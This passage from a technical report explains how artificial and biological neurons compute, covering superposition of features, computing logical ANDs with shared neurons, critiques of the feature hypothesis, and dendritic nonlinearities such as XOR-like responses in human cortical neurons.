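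With an elementwise ReLU, the next unit's weights can no longer compensate for the rotation. For example, one input to the layer might give (h₁, h₂) = (3, 1) and another (4, 0). With the original units, ReLU leaves both pairs unchanged, and the next unit receives 7 for the first input and 8 for the second. With the rotated units, the pairs are about (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, −2.83). ReLU turns both into (2.83, 0), so the next unit receives the same value for both inputs, whatever its weights are.

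Which changes of units does ReLU allow? Let h be the list of weighted sums and M the mixing matrix. We need some matrix N that satisfies

ReLU(Mh) = N ReLU(h) for every h

First, set one sum hⱼ to −1 and the others to 0. The right-hand side is then 0, so column j of M can't contain a negative number. Next, suppose one of the mixtures has positive weights on two units, j and k. Set hⱼ = 1 and hₖ = −b, where b is small and positive, and keep the other sums at 0. The left-hand side depends on b, but the right-hand side doesn't, because ReLU replaces hₖ with 0. So each mixture uses only one of the original units, with a positive weight, and since M is invertible, different mixtures must use different units.

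That leaves only reordering and positive rescaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, so the raw size of an activation means little by itself. But we can't replace the neurons with mixtures of them, which is why they form a privileged basis. Something similar should hold for biological neurons, since a firing rate can't fall below zero and each cell has its own threshold.

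The proof requires h to take every possible value. If a neuron's weighted sum is always positive, its ReLU has no effect, and rotation becomes possible again. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with a ReLU layer to reproduce its input. Training made all the layer's biases positive, which kept the neurons in their linear range. An architecture can therefore give neurons a special status that the trained network doesn't use.

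### Three features in two units

A network may also need to represent more features than it has units. Put three features in two units by giving each one a direction, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores the feature values x₁, x₂ and x₃ as the sum x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction and applying ReLU to the result. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two.

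| Features present | Stored in the two units | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The scheme recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active at once, it recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out completely. It therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

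The first unit responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others. The two storage units have no ReLU of their own, so we could rotate all three directions together without changing what the network does. The first unit would then respond differently to the features, so it makes little sense to ask what this unit detects.

In a circuit diagram of features, the −1/2s would look like inhibitory connections between f₁, f₂ and f₃, but they exist only because three directions have to fit into a plane. A preliminary note of July 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread calls such connections "interference weights" and states that they arise whenever two connected layers both hold features in superposition. Even a researcher who has found the right features would see many of these weights.

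In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that are nearly perpendicular can grow exponentially with n. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), conditions are favourable for superposition when there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

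### What sparsity does

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. They set each feature to zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise drew its value at random between 0 and 1. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

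The smallest case shows why. Take two equally important features, one dimension, and let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. The network can store x₁ and always guess the average for x₂, which costs an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store x₁ − x₂ and read the features back as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). That is exact unless both are active, in which case each feature is off by the smaller of the two values, for an expected error of p²/3. Sharing is better when

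p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7

At p = 0.1 it reduces the error by a factor of about nine. Elhage and colleagues likewise found abrupt switches between ignoring a feature, representing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension. They compare these switches to phase changes in physics.

They then put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes its neurons a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron was dedicated to a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active 8% of the time or less, every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. So a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but they can still fail to line up when features are rare enough.

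It is hard to know how far this carries over to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the features and made them sparse, but nobody has an independent list of the features a language model uses.

### Several signals on one wire

Engineers also make several signals share a line. Two telephone calls, each sampled 8,000 times a second, can take turns on a wire that carries 16,000 samples a second. Alternatively, each call can have its own band of frequencies, and the receiver separates the bands with filters. In principle, both methods recover every signal exactly, even when all the callers talk at once.

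The 16,000 numbers sent in a second can be treated as the activations of 16,000 units. Time slots assign each unit to one call, and frequency bands assign each call its own set of mixtures of units. Switching between the two is a rotation, like the one through 45 degrees, so it creates no room for a third call. Superposition would add one anyway, relying on the callers rarely speaking at once. Telephone engineers have also exploited silences, by giving a slot only to a caller who is speaking, but their equipment then has to send the receiver a label identifying the caller, whereas in a network the direction is the only label.

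A scheme called noise-based logic comes closer. It represents each number by its own noise-like signal and puts a set of numbers on one wire by adding their signals together. *Pairwise XOR and XNOR Gates in Squeezed Instantaneous Noise Based Logic* (2026) describes this as doing without multiplexing. But these signals extend over time, while an artificial neuron in a transformer outputs one number per token, so the sharing has to take place across neurons. In the three-feature example, a value of −0.5 in the first unit could mean f₂ or f₃, and the second unit's value is needed to tell which.

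A more serious problem with the comparison is that a wire is supposed to carry its signals unchanged, whereas a neuron applies ReLU to the mixture. Engineers try to keep shared lines linear because a component that distorts the total makes the calls leak into one another. In a neural network, ReLU removes small amounts of interference, as in the three-feature example, and also lets the network compute something new from features that share the same neurons.

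### Computing with shared neurons

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the problem of storing features from that of computing with them. Elhage and colleagues began to study the second problem by training networks to output the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU neurons can compute one absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 inputs without sharing. The researchers gave a 40-neuron network 100 inputs. Each neuron served one feature when the inputs were dense, but when they were very sparse, every neuron served many and the network still approximated the absolute values.

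In between, many neurons had a large weight on one feature and small weights on a few others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning. Some neurons also had roles that make sense only because features share neurons. For example, one neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and send its activation on with weight 1/2 to A's output and 2 to B's. Each feature then reaches its own output at the right size, but A also adds four times its value to B's output. A second neuron corrects this error by suppressing B's output whenever it would occur.

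Hänni, Mendel and colleagues proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that one layer can compute far more logical operations than it has neurons. Their task, Universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of m inputs, each 0 or 1. The obvious solution gives each pair its own AND neuron, like the one in the half-adder. In their construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the inputs. Every input in the subset has weight 1 and the neuron has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of those inputs are on. To find A AND B, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B.

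A small version with hand-picked subsets needs only seven neurons for seven inputs, which have 21 pairs. Each neuron reads four inputs:

| Neuron | Reads inputs | Activation when 1 and 2 are on | Activation when 1, 2 and 3 are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| N2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| N3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| N4 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| N5 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| N6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 |
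| N7 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair of inputs appears together in exactly two neurons, and no two pairs have the same two neurons. With inputs 1 and 2 on, the average for "1 AND 2" (N6 and N7) is 1. The average for "5 AND 6" (N1 and N6) is 0.5, and no wrong pair scores higher. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 therefore gets all 21 ANDs right as long as at most two inputs are on. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 on, the average for "1 AND 4" (N5 and N7) is 1, although input 4 is off. Larger versions work with more active inputs because each average covers more neurons, so one stray activation changes it less.

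### How much fits

If the m inputs arrive on separate lines, the number of neurons Hänni and colleagues need grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, their one-layer theorem gives roughly √m neurons for a fixed error, ignoring logarithmic factors, though their abstract states a weaker bound of m^(2/3). In deep networks the errors build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that clean up the activations. A network of width d can then simulate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5.

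*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to put a lower bound on network size, which limits how far such sharing can go. A network whose parameters take up B bits can be set in at most 2^B ways, so if it must be able to perform any one of K different tasks, depending on its parameters, B has to be at least log₂K. Suppose each task is to rearrange 1,000 features into a particular order. There are 1,000! orders, and log₂(1,000!) is about 8,530, so at 8 bits per weight the network needs at least 1,067 weights. A single square layer would need at least 33 neurons to hold them, though the argument doesn't show whether 33 would be enough.

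By the same reasoning, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ output features, each the AND of a chosen pair. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that do this with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, close to the minimum. A network of n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. This is far fewer than it can store, since storing m′ features can take as few as about log m′ neurons.

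Hänni and colleagues get about m²/2 ANDs from √m neurons without contradicting this bound, because the counting argument doesn't apply to Universal AND, a single fixed task with nothing to choose. The read-off weights select particular ANDs, and Hänni and colleagues don't include those weights in the count. Adler and Shavit require the chosen outputs to be in superposition too, ready for the next layer. For deep networks, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes Adler and Shavit's higher capacity, nearly n² against d^1.5 for Hänni and colleagues, to their cleaning up with a threshold after each stage.

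A proof that such networks exist doesn't show that training finds them, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Adler and Shavit's construction routes inputs into overlapping "computational channels", each belonging to a particular output, and they report that Adler and colleagues later found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy model of Universal AND and describes dense circuits, in which connections are widespread rather than confined to small subsets. It also points out that Elhage and colleagues' hidden layers were narrower than their inputs. That makes it hard to distinguish computing on features in superposition from simply working with few neurons.

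Bhagat and colleagues (2025) found no computation in superposition in another toy model that was supposed to show it. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that the outcome depends on the training loss. When training penalised the fourth power of each error instead of the square, the network learned all 100 features about equally well with fewer than 100 neurons. The best baseline without shared neurons had about 26 times the loss.

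Whether neurons share work may depend on how the training objective penalises errors, as well as on how sparse the features are. As a rough calculation, suppose a network can either get half its features exactly right and miss the rest by 1, or miss every feature by e. The second option gives a lower squared error if e² < 1/2, which means e below about 0.71. With fourth powers the limit rises to about 0.84, because they penalise large errors more heavily relative to small ones.

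### What one neuron computes when the work is shared

Neuron N6 in the seven-neuron network has a clear transformation, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₅ + x₆ − 1), and a clear tuning, since it activates when at least two of inputs 1, 2, 5 and 6 are on. If those inputs stood for French, poetry, dice and cooking, N6 would respond to French poetry and to dice in recipes, and a researcher would probably call it polysemantic.

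N6's role is harder to put into words. It supplies half the evidence for each of six ANDs, and no neuron serves only one AND. Saying that N6 "detects French poetry" would be true but would leave out most of what it does. Removing N6 would make those six ANDs fail and leave the other 15 intact. In a larger network, where 50 neurons might contribute to each AND, removing one would lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.98, and an experimenter might conclude that the neuron did nothing. One could still describe what a neuron does in such a network, but the description would be a long list of small contributions.

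Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of any two inputs can be read off, to a good approximation, from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no training. A researcher could therefore find "A and B" in a layer even if nothing in the network uses it. They conclude that successfully reading a concept from a model's activations is not strong evidence that the model uses the concept. In this report's terms, a successful reading shows how a group of units is tuned but doesn't establish the group's role.

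All these results assume that features are on or off and that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds for every feature in a real network, and they acknowledge that their whole framework could be confused.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

It would be a mistake to infer superposition whenever a neuron responds to unrelated things, because other arrangements have the same effect. Suppose a network has to multiply two inputs, x and y. It can use the identity

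xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Some of those neurons read x + y, so they activate when either x or y is large, and a researcher who varied one input at a time would call them polysemantic. But there are only two features and two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. A rotation recovers x and y exactly, which isn't possible when there are more features than dimensions.

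A network may also memorise. Three neurons can give eight items the codes 000 to 111, so each neuron is active for four items that may have nothing in common. Such a code may be only a lookup table, with no features in it. A neuron might also use its level of activation to separate meanings, with values near 1 for one thing and near 2 for another, which doesn't fit the assumption that a feature is a direction. Finally, a neuron may look polysemantic only because the observer lacks the relevant concept, as a neuron that responds to bats, whales and hedgehogs would to someone without the concept of a mammal.

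### Doubts about features

If neurons aren't the right units for explaining a network, directions in activation space might be. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two forms of this idea. The weak form holds that networks represent many things as directions, and Smith thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong form holds that a network does nothing except manipulate such directions. If this were true and each direction had one meaning that people could understand, a long enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the network.

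One difficulty is that concepts can be divided up in more than one way. It isn't clear whether a network should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds, or both. If a network represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe it. A method that looks for more features could list nine, one for each combination, and miss that every combination is made of a colour and a shape. Another difficulty is that some variables have no meaning outside the program they belong to. A loop counter, for example, is essential to its program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

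Smith also takes from Wittgenstein the idea that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. He had studied how small language models handle relative clauses, using directions found by sparse autoencoders (networks trained to pick out candidate features). Several directions seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural, but the text that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. Their tuning across a large body of text was therefore a poor guide to their role in this circuit. Lehky and Sejnowski's apparent edge detectors had the same problem, so replacing neurons with directions doesn't remove it.

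Smith's deepest objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. Some variable presumably records the choice, but there may be no part that represents the reason for it. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. The AlphaZero example seems too weak to support that conclusion, since the search is an explicit procedure outside the neural network, but it does show that a complete list of features could leave out how a decision was made.

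Simply adding directions together also loses information about order. If a network represented a sentence as the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. To address this, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks instead multiply a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role, in a grammatical sense), then add the products.

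For example, let cats be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1), and leave out the verb. The tensor product multiplies each number in the first vector by each number in the second, so cats as subject is (1, 1, 0, 0) and dogs as object is (0, 0, 1, −1). Their sum is (1, 1, 1, −1). With dogs as subject and cats as object, the sum is (1, −1, 1, 1). The second of these four units outputs 1 when cats are the subject and −1 when they are the object, so we can't say how it responds to "cats" without giving the word's position.

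McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to the internal vectors of seven language models. The equations include a further linear transformation, which can mix the products so thoroughly that no single unit shows a recognisable pattern. When the researchers replaced a model's vectors with the ones their equation produced, the model behaved largely the same. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

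The fitted equations worked even for words in positions where they had not appeared during fitting. For example, they handled "scientist" as a subject after fitting on sentences in which it never was one. The simpler picture could be kept by giving every combination, such as cats-as-subject, its own direction, but that would take 500,000 directions for 50,000 words and ten positions, and would give no reason to expect the equations to work for new combinations. Their success is good evidence that the models combine words and positions systematically, at least in arithmetic, logic, code and language, where researchers already have a good idea of what the positions are. It is less clear how to apply the method where nobody knows which fillers and roles to propose.

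## Measurements and models of a single biological neuron

The results on superposition assume that each unit applies one function to one weighted sum. Artificial neurons are built to do this, but only measurement can show whether a biological neuron does. The answer depends largely on the neuron's dendrites, because thousands of inputs arrive at different places along them.

### Dendrites as leaky cables

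Unlike an ideal wire, a dendrite is a thin tube of salty fluid with a leaky wall, so a voltage fades as it spreads. Wilfrid Rall worked out the mathematics in the middle of the twentieth century. Take a long dendrite of diameter d, with fluid of resistivity Rₐ and membrane of resistance Rₘ for a unit area. If V is a steady voltage measured from rest, the current along the tube is −(πd²/4Rₐ) dV/dx, and the current leaking out per unit length is πdV/Rₘ. Any current that disappears from the tube must have leaked through the wall, so

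λ² d²V/dx² = V, where λ = √(dRₘ/4Rₐ)

The voltage therefore falls with distance x from its source as e^(−x/λ), where the length constant λ is the distance over which it drops to about 37% of its initial value. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) uses Rₘ = 15,000 Ω cm² and Rₐ = 150 Ω cm. These values would give a dendrite 2 µm thick a length constant of about 0.7 mm.

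Real dendrites branch and join a cell body, and the measured decay can be much steeper. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, placed one electrode in the cell body and another in the dendrite. They found a length constant of 195 µm for steady voltages spreading towards the cell body, and 475 µm in the opposite direction. Over 400 µm, a voltage would fall to about 13% of its size when spreading towards the cell body and about 43% when spreading away from it.

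In a passive cable, a given current injected at either end produces the same voltage at the other end. The difference arises because a thin dendrite has a higher resistance than the cell body, so the current produces a larger voltage where it enters the dendrite, and a smaller fraction of that voltage reaches the cell body.

A dendrite also blurs signals, because its membrane stores charge. The cells that Gidon and colleagues studied had a membrane time constant of about 14 ms. If such a cell were a sphere, it would act as a low-pass filter with a cut-off of 1/(2π × 0.014 s), or about 11 Hz. Dendrites speed up the response by drawing current away from the cell body. After one time constant, the voltage reaches 63% of its final value in a sphere, but 84% at the point where current is injected into an infinitely long cable. Shapira and colleagues use this effect to explain why excitatory signals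 travel about 30% faster in these human dendrites than in a rat's (0.9 metres a second against 0.7). At 0.9 metres a second, a signal travels 400 µm in less than half a millisecond.

Even a passive dendrite does more than add up its inputs with smaller weights for distant synapses and some blurring in time. Neighbouring excitatory synapses push the voltage towards the same limit, so their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. An inhibitory synapse can also short-circuit excitation near it, as happens in the fly's T4 cells. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, lists the resulting AND-NOT operation among the computations that the standard artificial neuron leaves out.

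### Channels that respond to voltage

Many dendrites also have channels that open or close according to the local voltage. One important kind is the NMDA receptor, which needs both a chemical signal from the sending cell and a raised voltage in the receiving dendrite. At rest, magnesium ions block its channel. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, model the unblocked fraction as

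G(V) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V)/3.57)

with V in millivolts. G is about 1% at −75 mV, near rest, and about 19% at −35 mV. A synapse with NMDA receptors therefore has no fixed weight, since its strength depends on what its neighbours are doing. If enough of them are active, their current raises the voltage, which unblocks more receptors and lets in more current. This can produce an NMDA spike, a surge that may stay within one branch.

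When Li and colleagues simulated synapses with only AMPA receptors, whose conductance doesn't depend on voltage, several inputs together always produced less than the sum of their separate effects. When they added NMDA receptors and let the inputs arrive at scattered times, the combined effect was greater than the sum. So the same wiring can favour inputs spread over many branches or inputs bunched on one, depending on the receptors.

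A spike can also travel backwards, from the cell body into the dendrites. The review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* points out that it then affects much of the computation there. The cell's response to its next input therefore depends partly on whether it has just spiked.

### A neuron as a two-layer network

If branches can produce their own spikes, each one behaves somewhat like a unit. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* describes how Bartlett Mel and Yiota Poirazi came to think of a single neuron as a two-layer network, with the dendrites as the first layer and the cell body as the second. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel published this model in 2003 as *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network*. One can write such a model as

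output = g(Σⱼ aⱼ s(nⱼ))

where nⱼ is the weighted input to branch j, s is the branch's own nonlinear response, aⱼ is the branch's influence on the cell body, and g is the response of the cell body.

For example, suppose a neuron has four branches, each of which spikes when at least three of its synapses are active. The cell body fires when at least two branches spike. Six active synapses will make the neuron fire if they are distributed across the branches as 3, 3, 0, 0, but not as 2, 2, 1, 1. A unit that only added up six equal inputs would respond the same way to both arrangements.

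The number of such branches in a neuron is hard to measure directly, so researchers have estimated it from models. In one simulation that Shapira and colleagues review, a human layer 2/3 cell could support about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Treating each cell as a two-layer network, they estimate that the human cell has ten times the memory capacity of a rodent cell. They acknowledge it is still uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes, so the estimate may not apply to every cell.

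The two-layer model gives one way for a single neuron to compute XOR. Two branches, each excited by one input and inhibited by the other, can replace the two AND-NOT neurons of the three-neuron XOR net, and the cell body can replace the OR neuron.

### Can one dendrite compute XOR?

The proof that a threshold unit can't compute XOR extends to a unit with a smooth response curve, provided that the curve never turns downwards. For XOR, each input alone has to raise the output, so both weights must be positive. The output also has to drop back when both inputs are on, but it can't, because adding the second input raises the total further.

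A single unit can compute XOR if its output rises and then falls as its total input increases. This works, for example, when both weights are 1, the bias is 0, and the output is 1 for totals between 0.5 and 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Gidon and colleagues found a response of roughly this shape in human dendrites.

The researchers studied brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 27 epilepsy patients and three tumour patients. When they injected current into the dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons, many of the dendrites fired a kind of spike that no one had described before. Blocking sodium channels left these spikes intact, but blocking calcium channels abolished them. The spikes were tallest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank as it increased. According to the exponential curve the researchers fitted, a current about 40% above threshold would produce a spike a little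 over a third as tall as one at threshold.

In 17 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes triggered ordinary spikes at the cell body, while in the other 20 they stayed in the dendrite. Of 12 cells whose dendritic spikes were repetitive and reached the cell body, four fired *less* when the dendrite received more current. In one of them, currents of 260 and 275 pA made the cell body spike, but weaker and stronger currents did not. Injecting more current directly into the same cell body produced more spikes, as usual.

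The XOR result comes from a model. Gidon and colleagues simulated a neuron with two groups of 25 excitatory synapses, X and Y, on the same part of the dendrite, and gave its dendritic spike the kind of response curve they had recorded. Either group alone triggered a large dendritic spike, but the two together produced a small one. They described the dendrite as an XOR gate and the cell body as an AND or OR gate, so the neuron as a whole was not yet computing XOR. In a version with 35 synapses in each group and the calcium mechanism closer to the cell body, X alone made the cell fire 1.7 times a second, while X and Y together made it fire 0.54 times a second. Adding inhibition to the outer dendrite raised the rate for X and Y together to 1.5, because it moved the voltage towards the level at which dendritic spikes are tallest.

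Li and colleagues later obtained XOR at the cell body in simulations of three human neurons with different shapes. Each neuron spiked for either pathway alone and stayed silent for both, provided that its synapses were active at independent random times. When all the synapses in a pathway fired together, the XOR response disappeared. This is useful evidence about which inputs could produce the effect, but not an independent test of whether real neurons compute XOR, because the simulations use Gidon and colleagues' formula for the calcium current. In that formula, a spike that starts at voltage v has its current multiplied by

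K(v) = e^(−(v + 36)/11.7)

which is 1 at the threshold of −36 mV and 0.39 at −25 mV. The suppression by strong input is therefore built in. When Halassa says that human neurons can compute XOR, the support is a recorded response to injected current together with simulations of what it would do with two synaptic inputs.

### Fitting a deep network to one neuron

XOR is only one test of complexity. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for an artificial network that could imitate all of a neuron's input-output behaviour. They used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex, with excitatory and inhibitory synapses across its whole dendritic tree. They fed random spikes to these synapses and trained networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and whether it would spike in each millisecond.

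They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up decaying inputs and spikes at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit imitated it well. For the pyramidal cell, none of the many ordinary fully connected networks they tried gave a good fit. They got a good fit with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at successive moments. It had seven layers of 128 channels each.

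This network explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. Beniaguev and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9911 for its spike predictions. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so random guessing would give 0.5.

A high AUC can be misleading when spikes are rare. The integrate-and-fire neuron fired about 2.1 times a second, and its network had an AUC of 0.9971. In one comparison, the researchers set the network's spike threshold to give false alarms in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. Each second has about 998 silent milliseconds, so the network gave about two false alarms a second, roughly one for every real spike. Many of these false alarms may have missed a real spike by only a few milliseconds, but the AUC doesn't mean that 99.7% of the predicted spikes were real.

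Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, leaving AMPA receptors to carry the excitation. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units was now enough to predict its spikes, with an AUC of 0.9913. The network gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, the outermost branches of the main dendrite. Most of the extra depth was therefore due to the NMDA receptors, which also seem to let distant inputs affect the cell's spikes. However, four hidden units were enough in a separate simulation of one branch with nine NMDA synapses, so these receptors don't make every part of the cell complicated.

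The figure of seven layers is often quoted without its qualifications. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 artificial neurons, and seven layers of 128 would contain 896. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, since their training may have missed a smaller network. In principle, a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, so the depth needed depends on the width allowed. It also depends on the type of network. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* reports that a convolutional network with recurrent connections fits another detailed model of a layer 5 neuron well.

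A safer approach is to keep the artificial network fixed and compare how hard different neurons are to imitate. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2024) measures this difficulty with a Functional Complexity Index. Human pyramidal cells scored higher than those of rats, mainly because their dendrites are larger and branch differently, and their NMDA receptors are denser and more strongly nonlinear. This ranking doesn't require taking any particular number of layers literally, though a different kind of network could still change it.

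Fitch goes further, saying that each neuron has roughly the processing capacity of a whole neural network model from the 1990s. That seems to overstate what one cell could learn. Beniaguev and colleagues note that in their equivalent network, learning could change only the connections that represent synapses. The hidden layers represent the cell's fixed biophysics, whereas training can change every layer of an ordinary deep network.

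### Complex in general and simple in one condition

Arco Bast and a colleague at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior looked for the simplest description that would predict a cortical neuron's spikes in just one situation, when something moves a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They too began with detailed neuron models, which could produce calcium spikes and other dendritic events, and gave them realistic input from a simulation of the surrounding network.

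They grouped synapses by type (excitatory or inhibitory), by distance from the cell body in steps of 50 µm, and by how many milliseconds ago they had been active. They then searched for the weights that best predicted spikes. The result was a short formula:

P(spike) = f(Σ spatial weight × temporal weight − penalty for a recent spike)

The sum runs over the active synapses, with separate weights for excitation and inhibition. Inputs within about 500 µm of the cell body mattered most. The formula predicted the simulated spikes with 97% accuracy. The same formula worked for seven neuron models with very different shapes and channel densities, although the weights varied somewhat between models. Apart from the penalty and the use of time, the formula is close to the standard artificial neuron.

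This doesn't contradict the seven-layer result, because the two studies describe behaviour over different sets of inputs. XOR shows how that can happen. On inputs that are 0 or 1,

XOR(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

If x₁ and x₂ are never on together, the last term is always 0, and XOR reduces to addition. A researcher who recorded only under those conditions would correctly conclude that a sum predicts the neuron's output there, but would be wrong to expect the same when both inputs are on. If both were on in just 3% of trials, the sum would still be 97% accurate, but it would miss the one case that distinguishes XOR from OR.

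The same could be true of dendrites. If touching a whisker rarely activates enough neighbouring synapses to set off NMDA or calcium spikes, the model will include the mechanisms for these spikes, but they will hardly affect its output. Bast and his colleague don't claim that their formula covers other conditions, and it needs additional features for active whisking, in which a rat sweeps its whiskers over things.

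Neither set of inputs is typical of a waking animal. Random spikes all over the dendritic tree probably include many combinations that a brain never produces, while stimulating a single whisker in an anaesthetised animal leaves out many that a brain does produce. The seven-layer network is therefore a better guide to what a neuron could do, and the short formula is a better guide to what it does in one well-studied case. We don't yet know how much of the extra complexity an animal uses, and ELSC also leaves this question to future work.

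Neurons may also differ greatly. Gidon told Quanta Magazine that other parts of the brain contain many smaller, point-like neurons. Poirazi, who helped build the XOR model, asked why a neuron that could already compute XOR with two dendrites would need a more complicated mechanism to do it in one.

### The neuron as a controller

All these models describe a neuron as receiving input and producing output. In *The Neuron as a Direct Data-Driven Controller* (2024), Moore and colleagues instead proposed that a neuron acts as a feedback controller, somewhat like a thermostat. Its output affects other neurons or the animal's movements, and the consequences return to it through its synapses. The neuron uses that feedback to steer its surroundings towards a preferred state.

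In a toy version, let x be the distance from the preferred state and u the change in the neuron's firing from its baseline. Suppose that x grows by 20% at each step if the neuron does nothing:

x_next = 1.2x + u

If the neuron follows the rule u = −0.7x, then x_next = 0.5x, and the disturbance dies away. If the same neuron is in a loop where its output has the opposite effect, so that x_next = 1.2x − u, the same rule gives x_next = 1.9x, and the disturbance keeps growing.

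The neuron applies −0.7x in both loops, but this has a stabilising effect only in the first. Calling the neuron a controller is therefore a claim about its role in the loop, and recordings from an isolated cell could not confirm it, however precise they were. Testing the claim would require changing the loop, for instance by altering how the neuron's output affects its later input, and seeing whether the neuron adjusts its rule to bring x back. A neuron that kept applying −0.7x in the second loop would be a poor controller.

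### What a complete transformation would leave out

If we had a perfect model of a neuron, one that predicted every output spike from every possible pattern of synaptic input, we still could not learn from it what the inputs stand for. (The model would have to include the cell's chemical state, since neuromodulators can change how excitable its dendrites are.) Beniaguev and colleagues describe the random input they gave their simulated cell as meaningless, so their network reproduces a transformation but does not show the cell's tuning. They suggest using the network to work out how to make the cell classify handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. The network's hidden layers would be the same for either task, and only the synapses would differ.

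Nor would a perfect model of one neuron reveal what it achieves together with others. Halassa gives the example of the brainstem circuit that holds the eyes still after they move. It has to maintain a signal for where the eyes should point, although each neuron in it leaks. A neuron with a time constant of 14 ms loses 99.9% of a voltage change within 100 ms. But if a group of such neurons excite one another, so that a fraction w of their activity returns to them, the activity decays with a time constant of

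14 ms / (1 − w)

With w = 0.99, that time is 1.4 seconds. Someone who studied one of these neurons in isolation would expect its signal of eye position to fade almost immediately.

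## Recordings of what makes single units respond

Isolating a neuron cuts it off from everything in the world that it might respond to. To find its tuning, researchers have to record from it in a living animal while varying what the animal sees, hears or does.

### The frog's eye and Barlow's dogmas

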